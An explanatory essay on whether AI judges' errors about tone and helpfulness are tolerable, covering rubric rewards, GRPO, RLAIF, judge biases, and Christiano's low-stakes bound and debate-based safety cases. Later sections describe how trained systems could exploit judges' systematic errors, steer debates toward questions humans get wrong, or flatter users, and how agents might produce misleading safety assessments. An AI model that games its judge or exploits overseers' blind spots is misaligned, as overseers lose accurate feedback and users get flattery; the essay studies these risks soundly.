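# Whether AI judges' errors about style and helpfulness are tolerable because each one matters little

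## How an AI judge's verdict becomes part of a model's training

An AI judge is a language model that gives verdicts on another model's answers, either by choosing between two answers or by scoring one. Companies that build chat assistants use AI judges for qualities that have no answer key, such as whether a reply is clear, whether its tone suits the reader and whether it is helpful. Developers train the model on very large numbers of these verdicts, so the judge's mistakes can become the model's habits.

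A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used more than 32 trillion tokens for the models it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This phase, called pre-training, produces a model that can write fluently, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its post-training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them against several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

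Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and training pushes it to increase a number called the reward. For arithmetic or code, a program can set the reward by checking the result. The online textbook RLHF Book treats that kind of training as a separate stage from preference fine-tuning, which it describes as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Tone and helpfulness belong to the preference stage, where a program has no result to check.

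### One request and four answers

Suppose a user wants to sell breakfast from a van outside a commuter railway station. The user pastes a 200-word business plan into a chat assistant and asks for comments. The plan is tidy and cheerful, but its sales forecast is weak because it relies on one passenger in five buying breakfast every weekday. The developer has put this request into the training set, and the policy writes four answers to it.

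An AI judge now has to turn four pieces of prose into four numbers. It could compare them in pairs and rank them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe another common arrangement, which uses a rubric: a list of criteria, each with a weight. The judge receives the request, one answer and one criterion, writes a short critique, and returns "true" or "false". A simple sum then gives the reward:

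reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets ÷ total of all positive weights

Say the rubric for the business plan has four criteria, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Answer | Names the weak forecast (4) | Gives a concrete next step (3) | Is clear (2) | Is encouraging (1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| B | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.6 | 0 |
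| C | yes | no | yes | no | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | no | no | yes | yes | 0.3 | −1.4 |

The last column comes from group-relative scoring, which sets each answer against the others for the same prompt. A reward of 0.6 means little alone, since some requests are easy and some judges are generous. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4, converts the reward into an "advantage". *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the formula:

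advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ (the group's standard deviation + δ)

Here δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The four answers have a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.21, so answer A gets a push upward, answer D gets an equal push downward, and B and C get no push.

Now suppose the judge makes one mistake. Answer D is mostly praise, but it includes a stock remark that every new business faces challenges, and the judge accepts this as naming the weak forecast. D's reward rises to 0.7, which raises the group's mean. D's advantage goes from −1.4 to zero, A's rises slightly to +1.6, and B's and C's each fall to about −0.8. Group-relative scoring compares each answer with the rest of its group, so a wrong verdict on one answer also changes the advantages of the others. Training now pushes the policy away from B and C, even though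 the judge read both correctly.

The judge's verdict enters the policy's update as a reward, a single number for each answer. If the judge also wrote a critique explaining which sentences were good and which were not, the update doesn't use it. In GRPO, every token of an answer shares the same advantage, so when an answer wins, training makes all of it more likely, including a brusque opening that the judge marked down.

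The policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer scores help by training small policies on medical and scientific questions, once with true-or-false verdicts and once with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate than the true-or-false verdicts. The margins were often slim, and another AI judge did the final scoring. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the more accurate judge always trains the better model.

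Nothing so far stops the policy from moving as far from its starting point as the reward will carry it. Developers therefore often subtract a drift penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities for each token move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. In its textbook form, training maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and λ sets the price of drifting. The experiments in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* used a weight of 0.04. A smaller λ lets training push harder toward high reward. The strength of that push is the optimisation pressure, β, and in this formula β = 1/λ. (Many papers, confusingly, give the letter β to the penalty's weight instead.)

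Some developers anchor the policy more loosely. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured its model's drift against the previous policy, the one that had just written the answers. This kind of penalty makes each training step smaller but doesn't directly limit how far the policy can move over many steps.

### From human raters to AI judges

People supplied the verdicts first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number. The usual formula ties the gap between two numbers to a probability:

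P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The rater should be equally likely to choose either answer if their rewards are equal, and should choose A about 88 per cent of the time if its reward is 2 higher. The reward model can then score any number of answers without a rater reading them.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced human raters with a model for judgments about harm. The model compared two samples and picked the better one. Anthropic trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on these picks and used its output as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The AI judge's verdicts still affect the policy indirectly, through the reward model.

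DeepSeek has since removed that layer for tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek-V4 learned those tasks from a judge with a rubric, which DeepSeek calls a generative reward model. The judge is the policy itself, so one network writes the answers and grades them, and training improves both skills together. DeepSeek says this arrangement makes scoring highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations. The claim about annotations is easy to believe, but the claim about robustness is less so, because a model that overlooks the breakfast van's sales forecast when it writes may overlook it again when it grades.

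### The three jobs of a judge

An AI judge can choose training data, give the reward, or score the finished model. Moonshot used AI judges for all three with Kimi K2. To build fine-tuning examples, it simulated sessions in which a model used software tools, had a judge check each session against a rubric for its task, and kept only those that passed. During reinforcement learning, Kimi K2 compared its own answers in pairs on tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, and those comparisons supplied the reward. Moonshot then reported that the finished model won 85.0 per cent of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts.

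Moonshot's staff wrote some of the rubrics, and the company kept retraining the judge on tasks with checkable answers. It also cited more than 3,000 blind votes from real users, which placed the model fifth on a public leaderboard. The rubrics include detailed instructions about tone. One forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user, and others discourage disclaimers and hedging. Moonshot concedes that the judge may therefore favour answers that sound confident where caution would be better. For example, a reply to the business plan that began "I might be wrong about the local footfall" could lose marks for that caveat.

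Other laboratories describe parts of the same practice. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that Claude uses the company's statement of values to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. For *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used reinforcement learning to train for style, personality and helpfulness, with its most capable reasoning models giving the reward. It then tested the result on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence with 45 role-play scenarios. The prescribed judge for that test is Claude Sonnet 3.7, made by xAI's competitor Anthropic. Researchers outside the large companies also use AI judges. *RRC* (2026) lists AlpacaEval2, ArenaHardV2 and WildBench, which all rely on them, as common tests for models trained on open-ended tasks.

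### Why developers use AI judges

Developers use AI judges in training mainly because some tasks have no answer key. Training against checkable results has worked very well for mathematics and code, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the method does not carry over easily to work whose quality nobody can check directly. There is no test suite for a tactful comment on a business plan, for example, so a person or a model has to read the comment and judge it.

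People could judge a model's answers during training if there were fewer of them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (affirming or flattering a user against accuracy or sound judgment), an AI judge received the user's message, the answer from the model being trained and a rubric, and gave a score that the researchers rescaled to a reward between 0 and 1. The model was small, with 3 billion parameters, and trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 128 answers, which required about 128,000 verdicts. A person who spent one minute on each answer and worked forty hours a week would need about a year to judge them all. The researchers ran 41 versions of the experiment, for more than five million verdicts in total. Commercial laboratories train far larger models on far more tasks.

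Cost also determines which AI judge is used. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to distil an expert grader's critiques and scores of short stories into a rubric for a cheaper, weaker grader. The researchers wanted to use the weaker grader to train a model to write good short stories. In such a setup, the model learns from an approximation of the expert's taste, and where the two graders disagree, it learns the cheaper one's preferences.

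On the tolerant view, a misjudged comment about a breakfast van does almost no harm. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), whose subtitle calls post-training "robust to erroneous rewards", makes a similar but broader case. Applied to style and helpfulness, the view rests on five premises: that each error does little harm, that errors cancel out, that judges err independently, that the damage stays within style, and that developers correct it in time. Critics answer that the same mistake can recur across millions of verdicts, and that companies relying on the same or similar judges can all train it into their models. OpenAI described an example in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models began to use metaphors about goblins and gremlins often. A single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, even charming, according to OpenAI, but small incentives in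 training had helped turn the phrase into a habit that grew from one generation of models to the next.

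## What makes a verdict on style or helpfulness wrong

Calling the goblin metaphors a mistake assumes some standard by which an answer is better without them. At least four such standards apply to a comment on a business plan, and they can rank the same answers differently.

### Four standards for a good answer

| Standard | Question | Winner | How a developer could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
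| Immediate liking | Which answer does the reader prefer on finishing it? | D | Thumbs-up buttons, quick votes |
| Reflective endorsement | Which would the same reader choose after rereading and checking? | A | Ask the reader again later |
| Expert preference | Which would someone with long practice in the field choose? | C | Pay experts to compare answers blind |
| Effect over time | Which leaves the reader better off months later? | B | Follow up readers who received different answers |

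The winners in the table depend on a few invented details about the four answers to the breakfast-van request. Answer D, which is mostly praise, pleases the user most on first reading. The next morning the user rereads all four, finds nothing in D to act on, and prefers A, which says that one passenger in five is too many and suggests asking commuters on the platform whether they would buy breakfast. An adviser who has lent money to a dozen food vans prefers C, which only explains the same flaw, because the adviser knows that people who say yes to a survey often walk past the van.

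Answer B doesn't mention the forecast, but cheerfully suggests hiring a van for a fortnight before buying one. The user does so and finds out that the forecast was wrong, at a cost of a few hundred pounds instead of their savings. People would have responded to A's survey with promises, and C would have left the user with a worry and no way to test it.

The rubric for the business plan gives A the highest reward. A judge that applied it correctly would be right by the standard of reflective endorsement but wrong by the other three standards.

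Of these standards, immediate liking costs the least to measure, because users give their reactions for free. It is also the easiest to satisfy with flattery. Users typically like a sycophantic response at first but are less likely to endorse it on reflection.

Reflective endorsement is a difficult standard to apply because it depends on what the reader learns after the first judgment. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 writers who had compared passages of literary prose without knowing who wrote them. When they learned that they had preferred an AI's passage, some began to question their criteria for good writing, and some decided that the process and intention behind a text mattered more than its polish. A developer who uses this standard has to decide what readers should know when they reflect.

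### How much readers disagree

Experts and general readers do pick opposite winners. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old) write passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors. 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. On writing quality, the trained writers favoured the human passage by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI passage by 1.8 to one.

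The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the trained writers scored 0.41 and the general readers 0.08. The general readers leaned toward AI writing overall but seldom agreed about a particular pair, so an AI judge that predicts the group's favourite will be wrong about what many of its members prefer.

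The researchers next trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI passages, by odds of 1.9 to one among the trained writers and 5.4 to one among the general readers. Part of the trained writers' earlier verdict came from faults such as clichés, which the extra training reduced, so that verdict was evidently not a fixed dislike of machine prose.

Different readers look for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges explained their choices by flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly found that, among readers of short stories, a mostly lay cluster gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, while a mostly expert cluster gave more to the development of themes. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific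 Communication?* (2026), readers tended to find AI-revised scientific prose clearer and more exciting than the original, but they disagreed about trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human version and others strongly preferring the AI's.

Human ratings therefore reflect the taste of particular readers following a particular procedure. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) calls such ratings "not an unqualified ground truth". A report that an AI judge agrees with humans means little unless we know who those humans were and what they were asked to do.

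### Where taste admits no error

The philosopher David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) gives the classic statement of the sceptical view that nobody is ever wrong about style, then argues against it. On this view, an opinion can be false because it refers to something outside the mind, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so "all sentiment is right". Someone who prefers a brisk tone to a warm one is therefore only expressing a liking and cannot be mistaken.

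The objection holds for some pairs. Suppose two comments on the breakfast van make the same points equally clearly, one briskly and one warmly, and the user hasn't hinted at preferring either tone. A judge could choose either comment without making an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) says that if one person enjoys a Canary wine and another doesn't, neither thinks the other is mistaken. The entry also allows that a comparison between two very different works may have no right answer.

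Hume thought tastes were equal only when the objects compared "seem near an equality", and that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would look absurd. Philosophers still argue about whether such a ranking can be incorrect, but the dispute matters less for AI judges than for critics, because developers use a judge's verdict to estimate something outside the judge, such as what users enjoy, what experts approve of or which advice works. That estimate can be wrong even if every user's taste is beyond criticism. For example, a judge that rewards warmth is mistaken about a user who wanted brevity.

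Rating data often don't show which pairs have a right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied items where a rater could reasonably accept more than one rating. This can happen because the criterion is vague, such as "helpful", or because context is missing, such as whether the user has already paid a deposit on the van. Many rating tasks still force people to pick one option.

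Suppose 100 people must say whether answer A's tone is appropriate, and they split 50–50. Perhaps 50 firmly approve and 50 firmly object, or perhaps 35 approve, 35 object, and 30 would accept either rating and divide evenly when forced to choose. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot tell such cases apart using forced choices unless the task gives raters a separate option for "both are reasonable".

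One remedy is to let raters mark every rating they would accept, instead of forcing them to choose one. In a study of 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, a developer who chose a judge by its agreement with forced choices could pick one that performed as much as 31 per cent worse than the judge chosen by the fuller ratings. In a test on toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked best by the fuller ratings but second worst by forced choice.

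Ties also limit how far the sceptic's point applies to training. A judge can pick either the brisk comment or the warm one in a single tie without being wrong. But if it picks the warm one in all of a thousand such ties, its verdicts train the policy as though warmth were better, which is false.

### Perceiving a quality and deciding how much it counts

Two judges can see the same qualities in an answer and still disagree about whether it should win. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated perceiving a quality from deciding how much it should count. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers and asked 21 AI judges which answer in each pair was better overall. They asked separately which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

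Two judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9 per cent when they chose opposite winners. (These averages leave out two judges whose choices depended heavily on the order of the answers; including them lowers the second figure to 83.6 per cent.) In one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, but all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent opinion found answer A more insightful. On 21 hand-picked cases, seven human raters also agreed more often about the attributes (92.8 per cent of the time) than about the winner (57.6 per cent).

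To estimate how much each attribute counted, the researchers fitted a formula to each judge's choices:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d records which answer the judge rated higher on an attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and b is a constant. Each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data, but they differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave following instructions more weight than correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness.

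The breakfast-van rubric shows how much the weights can matter. If the developer swaps the weights for naming the weak forecast (4) and encouragement (1), B's reward rises to 0.9 and A's falls to 0.6, so B wins even though the judge reads every answer as before.

A judge can therefore misread an answer or give its qualities the wrong weight. If it counts D's stock remark about challenges as a mention of the weak forecast, it has misread the answer, and that is a mistake whichever standard the developer adopts. Giving encouragement four times the weight of the forecast is a mistake only by some standards.

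Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* that illustrates the distinction between noticing a quality and judging how much it matters. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one detects a trace of leather and the other a trace of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. The key proves that both men perceived correctly, but it doesn't settle how much a trace of iron should count against a good wine.

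Developers can change how much weight a judge gives each attribute without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from the preferred answers recorded in each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with those records rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The gain is modest, and one likely reason is that judges are least reliable at comparing answers on some attributes that matter a great deal. When judges chose opposite winners, they agreed only 64.2 per cent of the time about which answer was more factually accurate.

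The datasets also conflict. Wordier answers tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. A developer who fits a judge to a dataset adopts the taste of whoever labelled it, and making the judge more perceptive can't settle whose taste that should be.

### When AI judges prefer AI writing to experts' writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges did badly when measured against expert preference. The Meta researchers removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from a high-quality academic paper. An AI model read the rest and wrote a replacement of about the same length, and an AI judge compared the replacement with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for whichever section came first.

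The judges preferred the AI's section 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of the time, depending on the pairing of writer and judge. Rubrics made this worse, and with rubrics generated from instructions that GPT-5.6 had written, the AI's section scored higher every time. These rubrics tended to be long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that included a little of everything, which the researchers call a "mini-paper", met more criteria than an original whose author had deliberately left things out.

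Their remedy uses published expert writing and needs no new ratings. One model follows a set of instructions to write rubrics, and a judge uses them to score the human and AI versions of a section. Another model then uses the cases where the AI version scored higher to revise the instructions, aiming to raise the human version's score relative to the AI's. The researchers ran seven rounds of this on eight papers and checked the results on five others. On those five, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the AI sections. The revised rubrics reward sections that stick to their purpose, are selective about details and are concise.

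The reversal partly results from the procedure, which searches for rubrics that score the human's writing higher. But some evidence suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a human wrote the text. Well-written human papers beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on average, while poorly written ones beat it by only 0.37. Li and colleagues also used the rubrics to train a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B. They then compared sections that the trained and untrained versions wrote for their own papers, without knowing which version had written which, and preferred the trained model's sections by 16 to 2.

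Neither result shows that independent readers prefer the experts' sections to the AI's, so the case against the standard judges still depends on the assumption that the experts wrote better. The general readers who liked AI fiction might have agreed with the judges.

Rubrics fitted to expert writing can also miss flaws in style. Training with the method on stories raised Qwen's rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human authors scored 10. But it also lengthened the model's average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. Adding a reward, computed by a program from features such as sentence length, brought the average down to about 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

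### Random, consistent and shared errors

Once a developer has chosen a standard, a simple model separates the ways in which a judge can depart from it:

judge's score = quality by the chosen standard + b × trigger + noise

The trigger is a feature of the answer, counted as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. The judge wrongly adds or subtracts b points for that feature. The noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the answer.

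A random error comes from variation in a judge's ratings of the same answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had each of 12 judge models rate the same answers ten times and found that their ratings were inconsistent between runs. If an answer gets a 7 on one run and a 6 on another, nothing in its text explains the difference.

A consistent error comes from b. The checklists in *Aligning Autoresearch* produced one when sections that restated material from the rest of the paper gained marks they didn't deserve by the expert standard. Running the judge again would not expose this kind of error, because the text that triggers it is still there. *LLMs Judging LLMs* points out that the common practice of relying on AI judges implicitly accounts for chance variation in their scores but does not account for uncertainty about how good the judges are. A developer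 who averages many runs can therefore get a very precise score that is still wrong.

Different judges can make the same error. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 come from competing companies, yet both usually preferred AI sections to the experts' originals. If a developer had used one judge to check the other, the check would have confirmed the mistake wherever both made that choice about the same pair. Two judges' random errors can coincide by luck, but a common trigger makes their errors coincide repeatedly.

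## The argument that low stakes make errors tolerable

When the judge wrongly credited answer D with naming the weak sales forecast, nobody lost any money. Training on that verdict changed the policy very slightly, and no later user could have noticed the difference. On the tolerant view, the same is true of nearly every wrong verdict on style or helpfulness.

That may be right about each verdict alone, but a developer who wants to tolerate these errors in general has to extend the claim from one verdict to millions, from one judge to all the judges in use, and from a model's style to the rest of its behaviour. The five premises cover those steps.

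### What each premise is for

| Premise | Claim | What depends on it | Sections with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm | One wrong verdict does little damage | Developers needn't check every verdict | Sycophancy; manipulation |
| Cancellation | A judge's wrong verdicts don't all push the policy one way | Millions of small errors don't add up to a large change in one model | Consistent errors |
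| Independence | Different judges' mistakes offset one another | Several judges together are more reliable than one | Shared errors |
| Containment | Errors about style affect only style | The remaining damage is slightly worse prose | Effects beyond style |
| Correction | Developers notice and repair faults before harm builds up | Damage that does accumulate comes to an end | Notice and repair |

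The premise that each error does little harm is the easiest to accept, but it doesn't limit the total harm. Suppose training on wrong verdicts leads a model to use a stock phrase that takes each reader one second to read. Over 100 million answers, that adds up to more than three years of reading time. Perhaps the total still doesn't matter, since no reader loses more than a moment, but that needs a further argument.

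For a single model, a judge's errors add up to less when they partly cancel, as when the judge is too generous to one warm answer and too harsh on the next. They don't cancel when the judge gives credit for the remark about challenges every time, because each error pushes the policy in the same direction.

When one judge's errors don't cancel out, a second judge with independent errors can help. If one judge always overrates warmth and the other always underrates it, a developer can average their scores, and users can choose between assistants trained on different judges. Neither remedy works if both judges overrate warmth.

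The harm from a judge's stylistic preference depends on whether it affects only style. If a preference for confident prose only makes a model's sentences sound more confident, the result is some irritating prose. But if it also makes the model assign a higher probability to a sales forecast without good reason, the user may rely on that forecast and buy a van. An estimate of harm based on the prose alone would then be far too low.

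Correcting errors limits how long the remaining harm lasts. A developer who notices a bad habit within a week can tolerate a more biased judge than a developer who notices it after a year.

One premise can partly make up for another's weakness. If a judge's errors cancelled out perfectly, developers would have nothing to repair. It would also hardly matter whether errors cancelled out if developers repaired every fault within an hour. But the premises can also fail together. When two judges share an error, their errors are not independent, and a developer who relies on the second judge to find the first one's faults is less likely to correct it.

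### Partial versions of the argument

People who make this argument usually state only part of it. Alpesh Nakrani, who blogs about building with AI, recommends AI judges for work that is "High volume, low stakes per call", such as re-testing 5,000 responses after a change to a model's instructions. No single verdict determines whether the new version is released, because the developer looks at the overall trend. This reasoning combines the idea that each error does little harm with the idea that errors cancel out, and applies both to testing instead of training.

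The trend does little to protect against a consistent error, though. If the new instructions make the answers warmer and the judge overrates warmth, the average score will rise even if the answers are no better. Nakrani does limit the advice to judges with mechanical rubrics and checkable answers, which leaves out most judgments of tone.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the more optimistic speaker, Simplicia, comes closer to stating the argument outright. She cites evidence that a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when its training data contain twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings wouldn't likewise cause "a small performance reduction" instead of killing everyone.

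Her question sets a low bar, since many bad outcomes fall short of human extinction. She also says her evidence applies only if the correct label is at least slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Consistent errors can break that condition. The judge is usually wrong about answers that contain the stock remark about challenges, so a policy that learns from the majority of verdicts will learn the mistake.

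### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), defined low stakes precisely in 2021. He did this to study how to find a good training objective separately from the rest of the alignment problem, not to defend faulty judges.

He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The definition excludes any system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training, since retraining would come too late to undo the damage.

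The formal version uses three quantities:

- **T** is the number of decisions. For a chat assistant, each answer is a decision.
- **ρ** (the Greek letter rho) limits how much any one decision can matter. It is the largest possible difference in expected value between two outputs the system could give at some point, supposing that it behaves well ever afterwards.
- **k** is the latency. Before the system gives any answer, training has taken account of everything up to the answer k places earlier.

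The goal is for the system to lose, compared with an aligned system, no more than

constant × ρ × k × √T

which mathematicians write as O(ρk√T). The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it. Christiano noted that the bound means something only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

The formula comes from taking a run in which every answer is aligned and replacing those answers with the system's actual ones, one at a time. All later answers are still aligned when each replacement is made, so the replacement adds only the loss from that one answer. The total loss is therefore the sum of the losses from T separate decisions, each at most ρ.

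A standard result about online learning (training that continues as new data arrive) then limits the total loss. For problems with a simple shape, called convex, the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of answers. If the number of answers quadruples, the limit on the total loss doubles, so the limit on the average loss per answer halves.

Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but Christiano expected similar behaviour. He argued that if training fails to find the best possible network, that failure limits both the actual system and the aligned system it is compared with.

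Continued retraining also handles changes in inputs. Suppose the assistant learned to comment on business plans, and thousands of users suddenly start asking for comments on wedding speeches. At first, it may comment on the speeches as if they were business plans. But those requests soon enter the training data, and retraining improves the answers. Developers don't have to foresee the new requests, because each bad answer does little harm and the bad answers stop after a while.

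### How much the bound guarantees

Some arithmetic shows how strong the guarantee is. If one answer can lose at most ρ, then T answers can lose at most ρT. Taking the constant as 1 and dividing the bound by this maximum gives the guaranteed loss as a fraction of the total:

ρk√T ÷ ρT = k ÷ √T

Making each answer less important reduces the absolute loss, but not the share of the possible value that the system might lose. The stake per answer, ρ, cancels out of that share, which depends on how many answers the system gives and how quickly training catches up.

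| Answers (T) | Latency k = 100 | Latency k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | No guarantee |
| 100 million | 1% | 100%: no guarantee |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 10% |

With 100 million answers and a latency of 100, the system can lose at most 1 per cent of what was at stake. With a latency of 10,000, that limit rises to 100 per cent, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Real training usually does much better than this worst case.

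The formula is also looser than necessary. A developer can treat each run of k answers as one large decision worth up to ρk. There are then T/k decisions, and the same theorem gives a fraction of √(k/T), which is 1 per cent even with a latency of 10,000 over 100 million answers. The guarantee then depends on how many times the developer retrains the model. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 per cent takes 10,000 rounds of retraining, which would take more than 190 years at one round a week.

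### A faulty judge is a faulty objective

Applying this result to AI judges raises a bigger problem than latency. Christiano's derivation assumes a perfect objective, meaning that training rewards each answer by its true value. A judge's consistent errors make the objective itself wrong. If the judge adds points for a stock remark about challenges, the highest-scoring model will make that remark, and faster retraining will move the policy toward that model sooner.

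Retraining a model on new kinds of requests also makes the judge's accuracy more important. If the new requests are for wedding speeches, the model can write them clumsily at first because it will improve with training, but the judge has to score them correctly from the start, or the model will learn to write them badly.

Verdicts also differ from decisions in Christiano's sense, which are things the system outputs, such as one comment on one business plan. Verdicts are part of the training signal, and one choice of judge or rubric can affect all of them, so the choice of judge can be high-stakes even when every answer is low-stakes.

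In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the low-stakes assumption and allow for a faulty objective. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. Training relies on debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge decides who wins.

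Debate continues to train the agent while it is in use. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much damage as it could, then argue that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows. The argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few bad actions are enough. Even in low-stakes settings, they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of it.

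Their version of the bound has a second term:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong when debate training has worked as intended. Dividing by ρT, again with the constant taken as 1, gives a loss of k/√T + ε′. Suppose k is 100 and ε′ is 2 per cent. The guaranteed upper limit on the loss is then 3 per cent after 100 million answers and 2.1 per cent after 10 billion. This limit will never fall below 2 per cent, however long the system runs and however often the developer retrains it.

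Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in the judging to "wash out" during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those that arise when a claim appeals to human biases or emotions. They expect good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure. They also restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. Whether a comment on a business plan is tactful or warm enough is a value judgement, so their use of the low-stakes assumption lends little support to tolerating errors about tone.

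Three of the four researchers later wrote a more pessimistic paper with Aleksandr Bowkis about plans to hand over alignment research to AI agents. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The agents could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. Style and helpfulness also lack clear criteria, although a mistake about them seldom has such grave consequences.

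### Why a low error rate may not stay low

An estimate that a judge makes errors at least 2 per cent of the time comes from a particular set of answers, and training changes which answers the judge sees. The estimate may therefore not hold during training, even if a reader would accept that error rate in exchange for cheap verdicts.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK institute, raises this problem for debate. It says that a procedure might be safe if human judges made only random errors, but unsafe once they make systematic ones. Suppose judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. The implications for safety depend on which questions are counted. People might be right about nearly all the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could steer the debate toward the few strange questions that people get wrong. A low error rate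 on ordinary questions would therefore not ensure safety.

The same can happen with a judge of business advice. Suppose it is wrong about one ordinary answer in a thousand, always because it overrates the stock remark about challenges. If training leads the policy to include that remark in half of its answers, the judge could be wrong about that half, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. A developer who measured the error rate before training would have found 0.1 per cent and might have stopped checking.

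The post's suggested remedy is to make the debate robust to a limited number of errors in unknown places. One debater tries to establish a claim, and the other may overrule the human judge on up to a fraction ε of questions. In the idealised version, a claim succeeds only if it remains supported under every such set of corrections. To apply this, someone must still choose ε and decide which questions to measure it on.

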